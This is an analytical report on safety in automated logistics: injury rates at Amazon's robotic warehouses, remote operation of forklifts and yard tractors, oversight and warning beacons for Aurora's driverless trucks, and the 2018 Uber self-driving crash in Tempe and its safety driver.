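A scanner that stops a robot before it hits a leg does nothing for a strained shoulder. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran therefore separated two kinds of injury when they compared Amazon's robotic and conventional fulfilment centres. Their data covered more than 140 US warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, a summary of an early version. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) gives the main results:

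| Injury | What it includes | Robotic centres compared with conventional ones |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Broken bones, traumatic falls and other injuries that make people miss work | 40% fewer |
| Non-severe | Sprains, strains and repetitive-motion injuries, often followed by lighter duties but no missed work | 77% more |

The effect on total injuries depends on how common each kind is at a conventional centre. If a share *s* of injuries there is severe, the total at a robotic centre is 0.6*s* + 1.77(1 − *s*) times as high. The total rises by about 19% if the two kinds are equally common at the conventional centre, and falls only if severe injuries make up more than about two thirds of injuries there.

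Simpler comparisons of injury rates at robotic and other sites disagree. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, cites a union coalition's finding that robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than other sites. Engadget reports that Reveal, an investigative news organisation, found a 50% higher rate at robotic sites for 2016 to 2019. But Amazon gave GeekWire figures for 2022 in which robotic sites had a 15% lower rate of recordable injuries and an 18% lower rate of injuries that caused lost work time.

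Part of this conflict comes from different definitions of a "serious" injury. The coalition and Reveal counted injuries that led to lighter duties as well as those that led to time off, whereas Burtch and his colleagues classed light-duty cases as non-severe. If a fifth of the injuries at conventional centres were severe, Burtch's two percentages would combine to give a 54% increase, the same as the coalition's. If the share was higher, some of the difference remains unexplained.

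Amazon's 2022 figures are harder to reconcile with the study. If recordable and lost-time injuries were both that much rarer at robotic sites, less serious injuries must also have been rarer, unless lost-time injuries outnumbered them by more than five to one. The figures come from a later year, when Amazon may already have improved its robotic stations. The figures are also plain averages, which don't adjust for the goods each site handles. The Senate HELP Committee notes that Amazon uses robotics in some centres for smaller items, while other centres store larger ones. Robotic sites may therefore have fewer lifting injuries partly because their goods are lighter.

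### The Senate inquiry and Amazon's reply

In June 2023 Senator Bernie Sanders, who chaired the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), opened an inquiry into safety at Amazon's warehouses. Over 18 months, nearly 500 current and former workers described their experiences, and staff interviewed 135 people. Workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, while Amazon produced 285 documents. The majority staff published the results in December 2024.

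Amazon objects that 135 people are a tiny fraction of a US workforce of over 800,000, but how the workers were selected matters more than how many there were. A random sample of 135 could give a rough idea of common conditions. People who answer a call for accounts of their work are likely to include many with a grievance, so their accounts can establish that something happens but not how often.

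The injury rates in the report don't have this weakness, because they come from Amazon's filings with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. They cover all its warehouses, with and without robots. A recordable injury is, broadly, one that needs more than first aid or leads to time off or restricted work.

| Year | Amazon, recordable injuries per 100 workers | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
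|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

The 2023 average for warehouses of all sizes was 4.8. The Senate HELP Committee said Amazon's rate was 31% above that average, although the two rates it gives show a 36% difference. It also calculated that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of all other companies' warehouses every year from 2017 to 2023.

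Amazon and the committee's staff disagree most about which average to compare the company with. Amazon prefers the average for large warehouses because the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average. The committee's staff objected that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses have more than 1,000 employees. Those 168 employ nearly 80% of all workers at US warehouses of that size, so the average Amazon prefers mostly reflects its own warehouses.

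That objection is strong, but the figures are hard to reconcile. If Amazon's large sites had the company's overall rate of 6.54 and employed four fifths of the workers in this group, the other large warehouses would need an implausibly low rate, below 1, to bring the average down to 5.4. Either Amazon's large sites are much safer than its small ones, or the government survey behind the average and the company's filings do not measure quite the same thing.

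Amazon also points to a 28% fall in its recordable injury rate and a 75% fall in its lost-time rate between 2019 and 2023, while deliveries became faster. The company attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers and to fewer steps on the way, and denies that it pushes people harder. However, its recordable injury rate was 24% higher in 2019 than in 2017, so the fall from 2017 to 2023 was only about 10%.

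### Pace, task mix or reporting

Robots that bring shelves to people change the mix of tasks even if nobody works faster. If searching and travel take 70% of a manual picker's time, removing both could let the picker handle up to 3.3 times as many items an hour at the same hand speed. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran also analysed workers' online posts. Consistent with this estimate, some workers described pick rates two to three times as high as at conventional centres, according to George Mason University. They found the work less physically exhausting but much more repetitive, and some reported burnout or said they would "zone out".

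This could explain both parts of the result. Less walking and heavy lifting would mean fewer falls and broken bones, while more repetitions an hour would cause more strains. If the higher pick rates were typical, a 77% increase in lesser injuries per worker would still mean 12% to 41% fewer of them per item picked.

Pace seems to matter too, because the increase in less serious injuries was especially sharp around Amazon Prime Day and the winter holidays. The stations stay the same in those weeks, so the change of layout can't explain the peak. Temporary staff and longer hours might explain some of it.

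Amazon's own research came closer to testing whether work pace affects injuries. According to the Senate HELP Committee, a team called Project Soteria studied two policies from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the company paused discipline for missing speed targets and gave workers more time off. The team found that injury risk was lower under both policies and asked Amazon to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing productivity and delivery times. A second team later questioned the link between speed and injuries and suggested that workers' "frailty" was the cause.

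Amazon calls Soteria's analysis flawed and says it never used it. Staffing, absences and demand all changed during the pandemic, so any team would struggle to isolate the effect of two policies. In July 2024 a Washington state judge who had heard testimony about Soteria cancelled safety citations against the company, ruling that the state's regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon reports that the ruling survived an appeal, though ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* described an appeal as still under way. The ruling seriously weakens the claim about pace, but it does not establish that the pace was safe.

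The committee and Amazon disagree about what Amazon tested in a second project, Elderwand. The committee says the team set a limit on how many times a picker could repeat the same movements in a shift before the risk of back injury rose, and that Amazon decided not to enforce it. Amazon says it piloted forced breaks and found them ineffective. Both accounts could be true, because a cap on repetitions might help even if short breaks do not.

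A third possible explanation is reporting. If a site gives an injured worker lighter duties instead of sending the worker home, the statistics count a severe injury as non-severe, although the worker is hurt just as badly. This alone could produce both of the study's percentages only if about two thirds of injuries at conventional centres were severe and robotic centres used light duty far more readily. Amazon's company-wide figures are consistent with some shift of this kind, because lost-time injuries fell much faster than recordable ones.

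The committee's staff also alleged that Amazon's first-aid centres delay outside treatment and so keep injuries out of the records. Amazon denies this and says that OSHA found only small clerical errors. Under-recording would make the company look safer overall, but it would distort the comparison between robotic and conventional centres only if it were more common at one kind. The change in tasks is the best-supported explanation, and pace adds to it at busy times. How much each contributes is unknown.

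### Fixed pairs, swarms and full automation

In many warehouses the shelves stay in place, and mobile robots meet pickers in the aisles. The picker puts the items on the robot, which carries them to the packing area. Ghorashi Khalilabadi, Roy and de Koster (2025), in *Picking the best bot*, compared two ways to organise this. In a fixed pairing, a picker completes a whole order with one robot. In a "swarm", pickers switch between robots, so a robot may meet one person at the first shelf and another at the next.

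One study modelled a swarm of warehouse robots and human pickers as a closed queuing network, in which a constant number of robots and pickers circulate between travelling, waiting and picking. At a "synchronization station", a robot waits until a picker is free or a picker waits until a robot arrives. Throughput therefore depends on how long robots and pickers wait for each other. The service rates for different order sizes, layouts and travel times came from random simulations. Across 12,000 cases, the model's predictions differed from those of more detailed simulations by less than 2% on average.

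The swarm generally completed more orders, and its advantage grew as robots became faster or more numerous relative to pickers. A robot in a fixed pair gains little from extra speed because it waits for the same person at every shelf. Fixed pairs did better when orders were large, robots were few, and robots and people moved at similar speeds. INFORMS's *Finding the Best Ways for Humans and Robots to Work Together* (2026) adds that smaller warehouses may be unable to afford enough robots to benefit fully from a swarm.

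The 2% error measures how closely one model matches another, not how well either would predict the output of a real warehouse. A swarm might also tire pickers more, since they have less reason to pause when another robot is already waiting. Given the injury evidence, a manager would want to know whether it does before switching.

In *Warehouse and Logistics Automation Works Better with Human Partners*, De Koster and Roy (2024) drew on real sites and systems and found that a mixture of people and robots was often more efficient, more flexible and cheaper than robots alone. They studied fully robotic systems from suppliers such as AutoStore, Ocado and Exotec, which work in caged areas. Some can handle up to 1,000 storage and retrieval jobs per aisle in an hour. Beyond a certain number, however, the robots get in each other's way, and adding more no longer speeds up orders.

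One reason they give is that people keep finding small improvements. A manager at the logistics company CEVA said he would rather have 1% more performance every month than a single 20% jump. If the monthly gains continued, they would overtake the jump after about a year and a half. The article also reports that mixed sites can keep working by hand when the robots fail. It quotes several contented workers, but it does not give the number of sites or a table of costs, so readers can't check how often the mixed arrangement did better.

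Its most specific result comes from an experiment with collaborative robots. When pickers led and the robots followed, productivity was 8.3% higher than when the robots led. De Koster and Roy link this to self-determination theory, which ties motivation partly to a sense of autonomy. The article gives neither the number of participants nor the length of the experiment, and the gain might shrink once the novelty wears off.

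De Koster and Roy use the heading "Keeping a Human in the Loop" to mean that people should do part of the work, whether or not they have any authority over the fleet. A picker who leads a robot down an aisle has some control over that robot but none over the software that assigned the order. Neither this study nor the Rotterdam simulation varied the number of fleet supervisors, what they could stop, or how quickly they responded, so neither can show whether closer supervision would make a warehouse safer or more productive.

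## Remote operation of forklifts, yard tractors and driverless trucks

After workers pack an order, a forklift loads it into a trailer, a yard tractor moves the trailer between the loading dock and a parking space, and a truck hauls it down the highway. Companies have connected all three kinds of machine to people in remote offices. Those people drove the forklifts and the yard tractor, but Aurora's remote staff can only give advice to its driverless trucks.

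Speed accounts for much of this difference. With the 0.3-second round trip assumed earlier, a forklift moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.6 metres before a remote driver's command can take effect, while a truck at 65 mph travels 8.7 metres.

### Forklifts driven from a desk

Phantom Auto started with software that let a trained person take over a driverless car through a cellular connection and steer it past roadworks or through bad weather. In April 2019, amid what Insurance Journal (2019) called disillusionment with self-driving cars, the company expanded into forklifts, delivery robots and yard tractors.

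Phantom's forklift service used human-in-the-loop control. *No Hardhat Required*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a console with a steering wheel, pedals and screens showing the views in front, behind and to the sides. According to Forkliftaction's *Driving forklifts from home*, the forklifts also carried microphones so that the driver could hear a colleague shout a warning. A shout comes late, though, and if the driver needs a second to react, a forklift reversing at 2 metres per second travels 2.6 metres before it starts to brake. A protective stop avoids most of that delay.

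A driver could "teleport", in the words of Inside Logistics' *Phantom Auto shutting down*, from one forklift to another with a click, even one in a different warehouse. The driver still controlled only one machine at a time, so any saving in labour had to come from idle time. If each forklift works for 20 minutes in an hour, one person could in principle cover three, as long as no two are needed at once. After each switch, the driver has to work out who is walking nearby and what is behind the racks, which someone on the floor would have seen on the way to the forklift.

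If the connection lagged or failed, software on the forklift brought it to a safe stop. Stopping by default causes few problems in a warehouse, except perhaps when the forks are holding a load high above an aisle.

Phantom Auto closed in March 2024, after seven years. Its co-founder Shai Magzimof blamed market conditions and insufficient funding, according to Forkliftaction's *Phantom Auto halts operations* (2024). Nico writes in *Drive from Home*, a newsletter on failed start-ups, that the company had raised $95 million. Neither founder claimed that remote forklifts were slow or dangerous, and the closure does not show that they were. But a service that needs one driver for every moving forklift saves less labour than one whose forklifts mostly drive themselves.

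The logistics company ArcBest tried the second approach. It modified Phantom's forklifts to drive themselves around its warehouses and call a person only for complex tasks, such as stacking pallets and unloading trucks. The person then drove the forklift, which is human-in-the-loop control. Bainbridge warned about leaving people the tasks that automation can't do, but people who unload trucks all day at least stay in practice. *No Hardhat Required* predates Phantom's closure and does not report how often the forklifts needed help, which would determine how many forklifts one person could serve. It describes a similar arrangement at the Swedish company Einride, whose electric trucks carry cargo around factories while remote operators stand by to take over the driving.

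### Four days in an Atlanta truck yard

Yard tractors move trailers around warehouse lots. In February 2019 Ben Shukman, a Phantom Auto employee, drove one in Atlanta for four days from an office in Mountain View, California, 2,500 miles away. He picked up trailers, towed them around the lot and backed them into loading docks and parking spaces, according to The Star's *US startup tries remote-control trucks* (2019).

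When a remote driver backs up a trailer, small errors in its angle grow during the connection delay, but the driver can easily correct them at walking pace. If the tractor reverses in a straight line at speed *v* and the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axles is *L*, a small angle between tractor and trailer grows at a rate of about *v*/*L*. For a 12-metre trailer at 1 metre per second, that is about 8% per second, or 2.5% during a 0.3-second delay. At 5 metres per second, the angle would grow by about 13% during the same delay.

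The trial showed that one person could do the job from across the country. The Star's account doesn't include the number of trailers moved, the number of collisions or a comparison with a driver in the cab, so it can't show whether the remote driver was as fast or as safe.

### Aurora's specialists

Aurora's remote specialists can send its trucks guidance on problems such as an unusual road closure, but they cannot drive the trucks remotely. Interiano describes this as a security measure too, because an intruder could not drive them remotely either.

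The specialists work at Aurora's own sites in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh. Applicants need a basic driver's licence and at least five years of driving history, though some specialists used to drive trucks for Aurora and hold commercial licences. They work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between four-day and three-day weeks, for an average of 42 hours a week. They must leave the workstation during breaks. Aurora trains them to manage fatigue and restricts phones and irrelevant conversation in the room.

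Whether 12 hours is too long depends on how busy the specialist is. One who answers requests continuously may tire, while one who gets two requests a night has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene after hours of waiting. Senator Markey asked how often the trucks request help and how long they wait for it, but Aurora gave neither figure.

He also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Aurora replied that its specialists only advise, but it didn't list any events or say that there had been none. The company probably has the evidence, since it records each session under the specialist's name and does a safety analysis if a crash happens during one. Its claim that the truck stays safe when nobody answers is therefore a design requirement that no published results support.

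### The observer in the driver's seat

Aurora sent its first driverless truck from Dallas to Houston on April 27, 2025, with chief executive Chris Urmson in the back seat. Less than three weeks later, the company put an observer in the driver's seat, Axios reported in *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025).

PACCAR, which had built the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer in the front seat. *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) attributes the request to "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", meaning the truck rather than Aurora's driving system. Urmson considered an observer unnecessary but agreed out of respect for a long-standing partner. Observers had already been riding in the back on some trips.

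Accounts differ on what the observer in the driver's seat could do. Urmson wrote that this person "will not operate the vehicle" and that the ADS would handle everything, including pulling over. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to intervene if needed. Both can be right, because Urmson described the observer's job, and anyone in that seat can reach the wheel and the brake.

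The observer's role depends on instructions that Aurora did not publish. The observer is on the loop, and in effect a safety driver, if told to brake when a part fails, but is only a passenger if told to leave the controls alone. PACCAR's request makes more sense if it expected the observer to brake, since an observer could report faults just as well from the back seat. Urmson's evidence that nobody was needed included more than 6,000 driverless miles, or about 30 runs of 200 miles, which is far too few to reveal a part that rarely fails.

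Since then, Aurora has again run at least some trips with the driver's seat empty. Formosa Deportiva's *Autonomous trucking company Aurora looks to accelerate toward profitability*, a repost of a CNBC report from September 2026, describes a trip of more than three hours with Urmson and a reporter in the cab and nobody behind the wheel. Aurora launched a second generation of driverless trucks in July 2026, which FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) links to the International LT. Another manufacturer makes that model, so PACCAR's concern about its own parts presumably does not apply to those trucks.

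Most of Aurora's trucks were not yet driverless at that point. The company had 109 heavy trucks in April 2026, according to *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), a notice from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking companies. CNBC counted 20 driverless ones in September. In late October Aurora told shareholders it expected to have 200 by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Its competitor Kodiak has delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with a safety observer aboard and plans to remove the observer within months, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*.

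### Where a truck can stop

Suppose a truck travelling at 65 mph requests help with a lane closure and gets no answer. If nothing else is wrong, it can drive to the next exit and stop off the highway. A truck with a blown tyre may get only as far as the shoulder. If it can no longer steer, or if roadworks have closed the shoulder, it may have to stop in a traffic lane. Stopping gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, takes 19 seconds and 280 metres, so the truck has to choose where to stop well in advance.

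In the easy case that CNBC's reporter saw, the truck left the highway for less than a minute to reset its hazard lights, which had come on for no known reason. A harder case would be a truck that has stopped in a lane and can't find a way to continue. Aurora's specialists can't drive it onto the shoulder, whereas a Phantom driver could move a forklift out of an aisle. If the truck rejects the specialists' suggestions, someone has to travel to it.

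Meanwhile, other traffic keeps approaching the stopped truck. A driver who is travelling at 65 mph, takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 133 metres to stop. From the same speed and with the same reaction time, a loaded truck that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 178 metres. In a warehouse, the fleet software can send other robots round a blocked aisle, but nobody can reroute the drivers on Interstate 45 this way. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* reports that the trucks also cannot sound their horns autonomously.

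### Who sets out the warning triangles

Federal rules rely on the truck driver to warn this traffic. When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles or a set of flares. On a divided highway, the triangles go about 10, 100 and 200 feet (3, 30 and 61 metres) behind the truck. The approaching driver in the example above must notice the farthest triangle from at least 72 metres away to stop in time.

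In 2025 Aurora planned to send a person from another truck to set out the warning triangles. It told the trucking magazine Land Line that its trucks were often about ten minutes apart and that some had people aboard who could do this (*Aurora deployment prompts questions about warning device regulation*, 2025). The rule allows at most ten minutes to set out the triangles, so a helper ten minutes away would miss the deadline.

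Aurora's preferred solution was to replace the triangles with flashing amber beacons on the cab, which the truck can switch on by itself.

| Period | Warning from a driverless Aurora truck, besides hazard lights | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2025 | Triangles, set out by someone from another truck | 10 minutes |
| October 2025 to October 2026, under temporary waivers | Beacons on the cab | 10 minutes |
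| October 2026 to October 2031, under an exemption | Beacons on the cab | 5 minutes |

*FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes the five-minute limit and the requirements to report crashes within five days and file annual reports.

Unlike warning triangles, beacons don't require anyone to walk along a highway to place them, and they can start flashing as soon as the truck stops. If 1,500 vehicles an hour pass a stopped truck and the driver takes the full ten minutes to set out triangles, 250 vehicles will pass before the triangles are in place, though the truck's hazard lights will warn them.

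It is much less clear how well other drivers respond to beacons. FMCSA rejected a first application from Waymo and Aurora in December 2024. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) describes the two studies supporting the application. In one, which Waymo sponsored, 48 people drove round a test track and came upon a stopped truck in three places. They preferred beacons to triangles as a signal that a truck had stopped. In the other, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record over 7,000 passing vehicles. Drivers responded to beacons about as often as to triangles and at similar distances, and a similar share moved over to leave more room.

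The Aurora study is the stronger of the two because its drivers did not know anyone was observing them. But it covered only one stretch of one road, and neither report describes the weather. The agency concluded that the data could not support a nationwide exemption for every company, especially since the application specified so little about the beacons' design.

FMCSA's October 2025 *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* specifies forward- and rear-facing warning lights with redundant power sources, mounted at least 100 inches above the ground. The lights may extend the vehicle's total width to 122 inches. Since a standard trailer is 102 inches wide, they can stick out by up to 10 inches on each side, which lets drivers behind see them past the trailer. On a bend, or if the truck jackknifes, the trailer can still hide a light.

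In the waiver's first three months, 34 trucks travelled over 500,000 miles and used their beacons for nearly ten hours, with no collisions while stopped. Ten hours is too short to show that such collisions are rare, because having no crashes in that time rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one crash every 3.3 hours. Many of the trucks probably also had someone aboard, since Aurora did not announce 500,000 driverless miles until October 2026.

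FMCSA granted the five-year exemption that month. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, a truckers' group that publishes Land Line, had objected that beacons may not work if a truck tips over or loses power. The agency replied that triangles can also fall over, and that a driver may misplace them or be too badly hurt to place them. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports that the agency had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often than triangles. That lack of data is a weak basis for the decision, because the law requires the agency to find that safety is likely to be at least as good under the exemption. Aurora's second application relied on the two studies from the first, plus the ten hours of beacon use.

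Kostas Giannoulias, a van driver from the same region's freight trade, has challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. On October 5, the court refused to suspend them while it considers the case, and he asked it to reconsider.

Experience will accumulate quickly if Aurora meets its goal of having more than 30,000 trucks on the road by 2030. If those trucks stop as often and for as long as the first 34 did, they will spend about 35,000 hours a year at the roadside with their beacons flashing.

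## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's instructions to its safety drivers are public, unlike Aurora's instructions to its observers. A safety driver sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle and must take over when the automation fails. On March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was doing this job alone in Tempe, Arizona, in a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS. At 9:58 p.m., the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph speed limit. BusinessLIVE (2023) calls this the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle.

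### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's sensor data and video from a camera facing the driver. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

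| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the ADS did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 44 mph | Drove normally | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her by lidar as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
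| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
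| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengaged when Vasquez steered | Turned the wheel to the left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car's radar detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, which was far enough to stop. But the ADS never recognised that she was walking across the road. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the classification, so each change left Herzberg with no history of movement. The ADS predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

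### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. The software therefore suppressed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. During that second, the ADS could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but the ADS didn't alert the driver that the second had begun. After that second, the car braked as hard as Uber allowed if this could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car only sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

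When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level, longer than it had left. With this limit in place, removing the one-second delay would have helped only a little, because the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more.

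The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the braking system could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its own systems switched on. In the simulations, these systems warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

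### A driver with a monitor's job

Uber required Vasquez to watch the road and the ADS, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The ADS did all the driving, including turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. She was formally responsible for preventing a crash, but in practice she was on the loop, and for most of the drive she only had to watch.

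The SAE levels describe Vasquez's job poorly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from an Arizona law journal, classifies the car as level 3, while the NTSB thought Uber was aiming for level 4. At both levels the system is supposed to watch the road, but Uber gave that task to Vasquez, as carmakers do with drivers who use partial automation.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So she could respond to a request, at least when she had a few seconds. In the crash itself, she got no request until 0.2 seconds before impact. In Koopman's terms, Uber relied on her as a supervisor, who has to notice the problem herself, but she wasn't watching the road.

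The camera showed that she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming service showed that her account played a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time.

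*Death By Uber 1*, a critique by the human-factors specialist Green, gives a different version of the driver's account, in which she was only listening to the show and was looking at a second phone with the messaging app that Uber used to contact its drivers. If so, Uber had given her a task that took her eyes off the road. She failed to watch the road in either version, but Uber is more responsible for that failure in the second.

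### What an attentive driver could have done

There was no latency, so an attentive driver's chances of avoiding the crash depended largely on how soon that driver noticed Herzberg. Police tested visibility four nights later with an officer standing in for her, and another officer driving the same Volvo could see the stand-in from 194 metres away. The test shows that a driver could have seen Herzberg, but not when a driver would have noticed her, because the officer at the wheel was going only 5 mph and knew what to look for.

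The NTSB considered that an attentive driver might have noticed Herzberg later than the automated driving system (ADS) did. When the ADS first detected her, the car was still on a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres away from her, and from then on an attentive driver would probably have had her in view. The agency calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped the car in time.

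That limit seems slightly too strict. It roughly equals the 3.9 seconds minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. The car needed 22 metres to stop, which left 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, in which to start braking.

A driver with the 2.5-second reaction time assumed in the earlier example would have stopped just short of Herzberg, while one who took 3 seconds would have hit her at about 27 mph. Swerving, or slowing down enough for her to walk clear, might also have worked. An attentive driver could therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, though with little time to spare. The out-of-the-loop problem could have delayed the driver's reaction by at least that much, and experiments on takeovers have tried to measure the delay.

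When Vasquez looked up, the car was about 18 metres from Herzberg and would have needed 20 metres to stop even if she had braked instantly.

### One person instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. The second sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded how the ADS behaved. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver. This let the company run more test cars with the same staff. But the driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice if the driver used a phone.

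Uber's managers seldom watched the camera's videos of drivers unless someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Green, citing a 2022 article in Wired, reports that days before the crash an Uber supervisor had called for Uber to put the second person back in the cars, because cars with one person in them often came back damaged.

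If two people in a car each miss one hazard in ten, and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. The real benefit would be smaller, because the second person is sometimes looking at a laptop and each may rely on the other to watch. The second person also has no brake pedal and would usually have to shout a warning, which takes time. The main benefit may be that drivers are less likely to stream a television show with a colleague beside them.

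The benefit of having a second person in the car can't be measured from a single crash. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, with one death. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one death per 100,000 miles to one per 22 million. The mileage also combines trips with one and two people in the car, so it does not show whether removing the second person made a fatal crash more likely.

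### Competing explanations and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture at Uber, whose test division had no safety department or formal safety plan at the time. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

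Green argues that this conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis, which found that people are very poor at monitoring automation. He has a point, because a company that relies on one person to watch for rare failures should expect that person to miss some. But the vigilance decrement does not fully explain what Vasquez did. The show started playing at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car entered a public road, so boredom on that drive can't have been the reason. Familiarity might have been, since she had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving.

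An attentive driver could have prevented the death, and so could software that kept Herzberg's earlier positions or Volvo's own emergency braking. Choosing which missing safeguard to call the probable cause is partly a matter of judgment, and the NTSB does not decide legal blame. Uber was best placed to provide most of these safeguards because it designed the automated driving system, switched off Volvo's braking, and controlled the crew and the camera checks.

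Arizona's role was less direct. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test a car with someone inside, so no official reviewed Uber's plans for dealing with inattentive drivers. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no guidance on testing then either. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that street-safety advocates wanted the road's designers held responsible as well. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

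Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 they said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal. In September 2020 they charged her with negligent homicide, which carried a sentence of at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. The plea deal allowed the court to reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much attention a company can reasonably expect from someone in her job.

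### How testing changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and required a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. If a chime had sounded after three seconds in Tempe, Vasquez would have had about 1.8 seconds to start braking. The reports might have helped more, since they could have alerted a supervisor to her habit of looking away long before that night.

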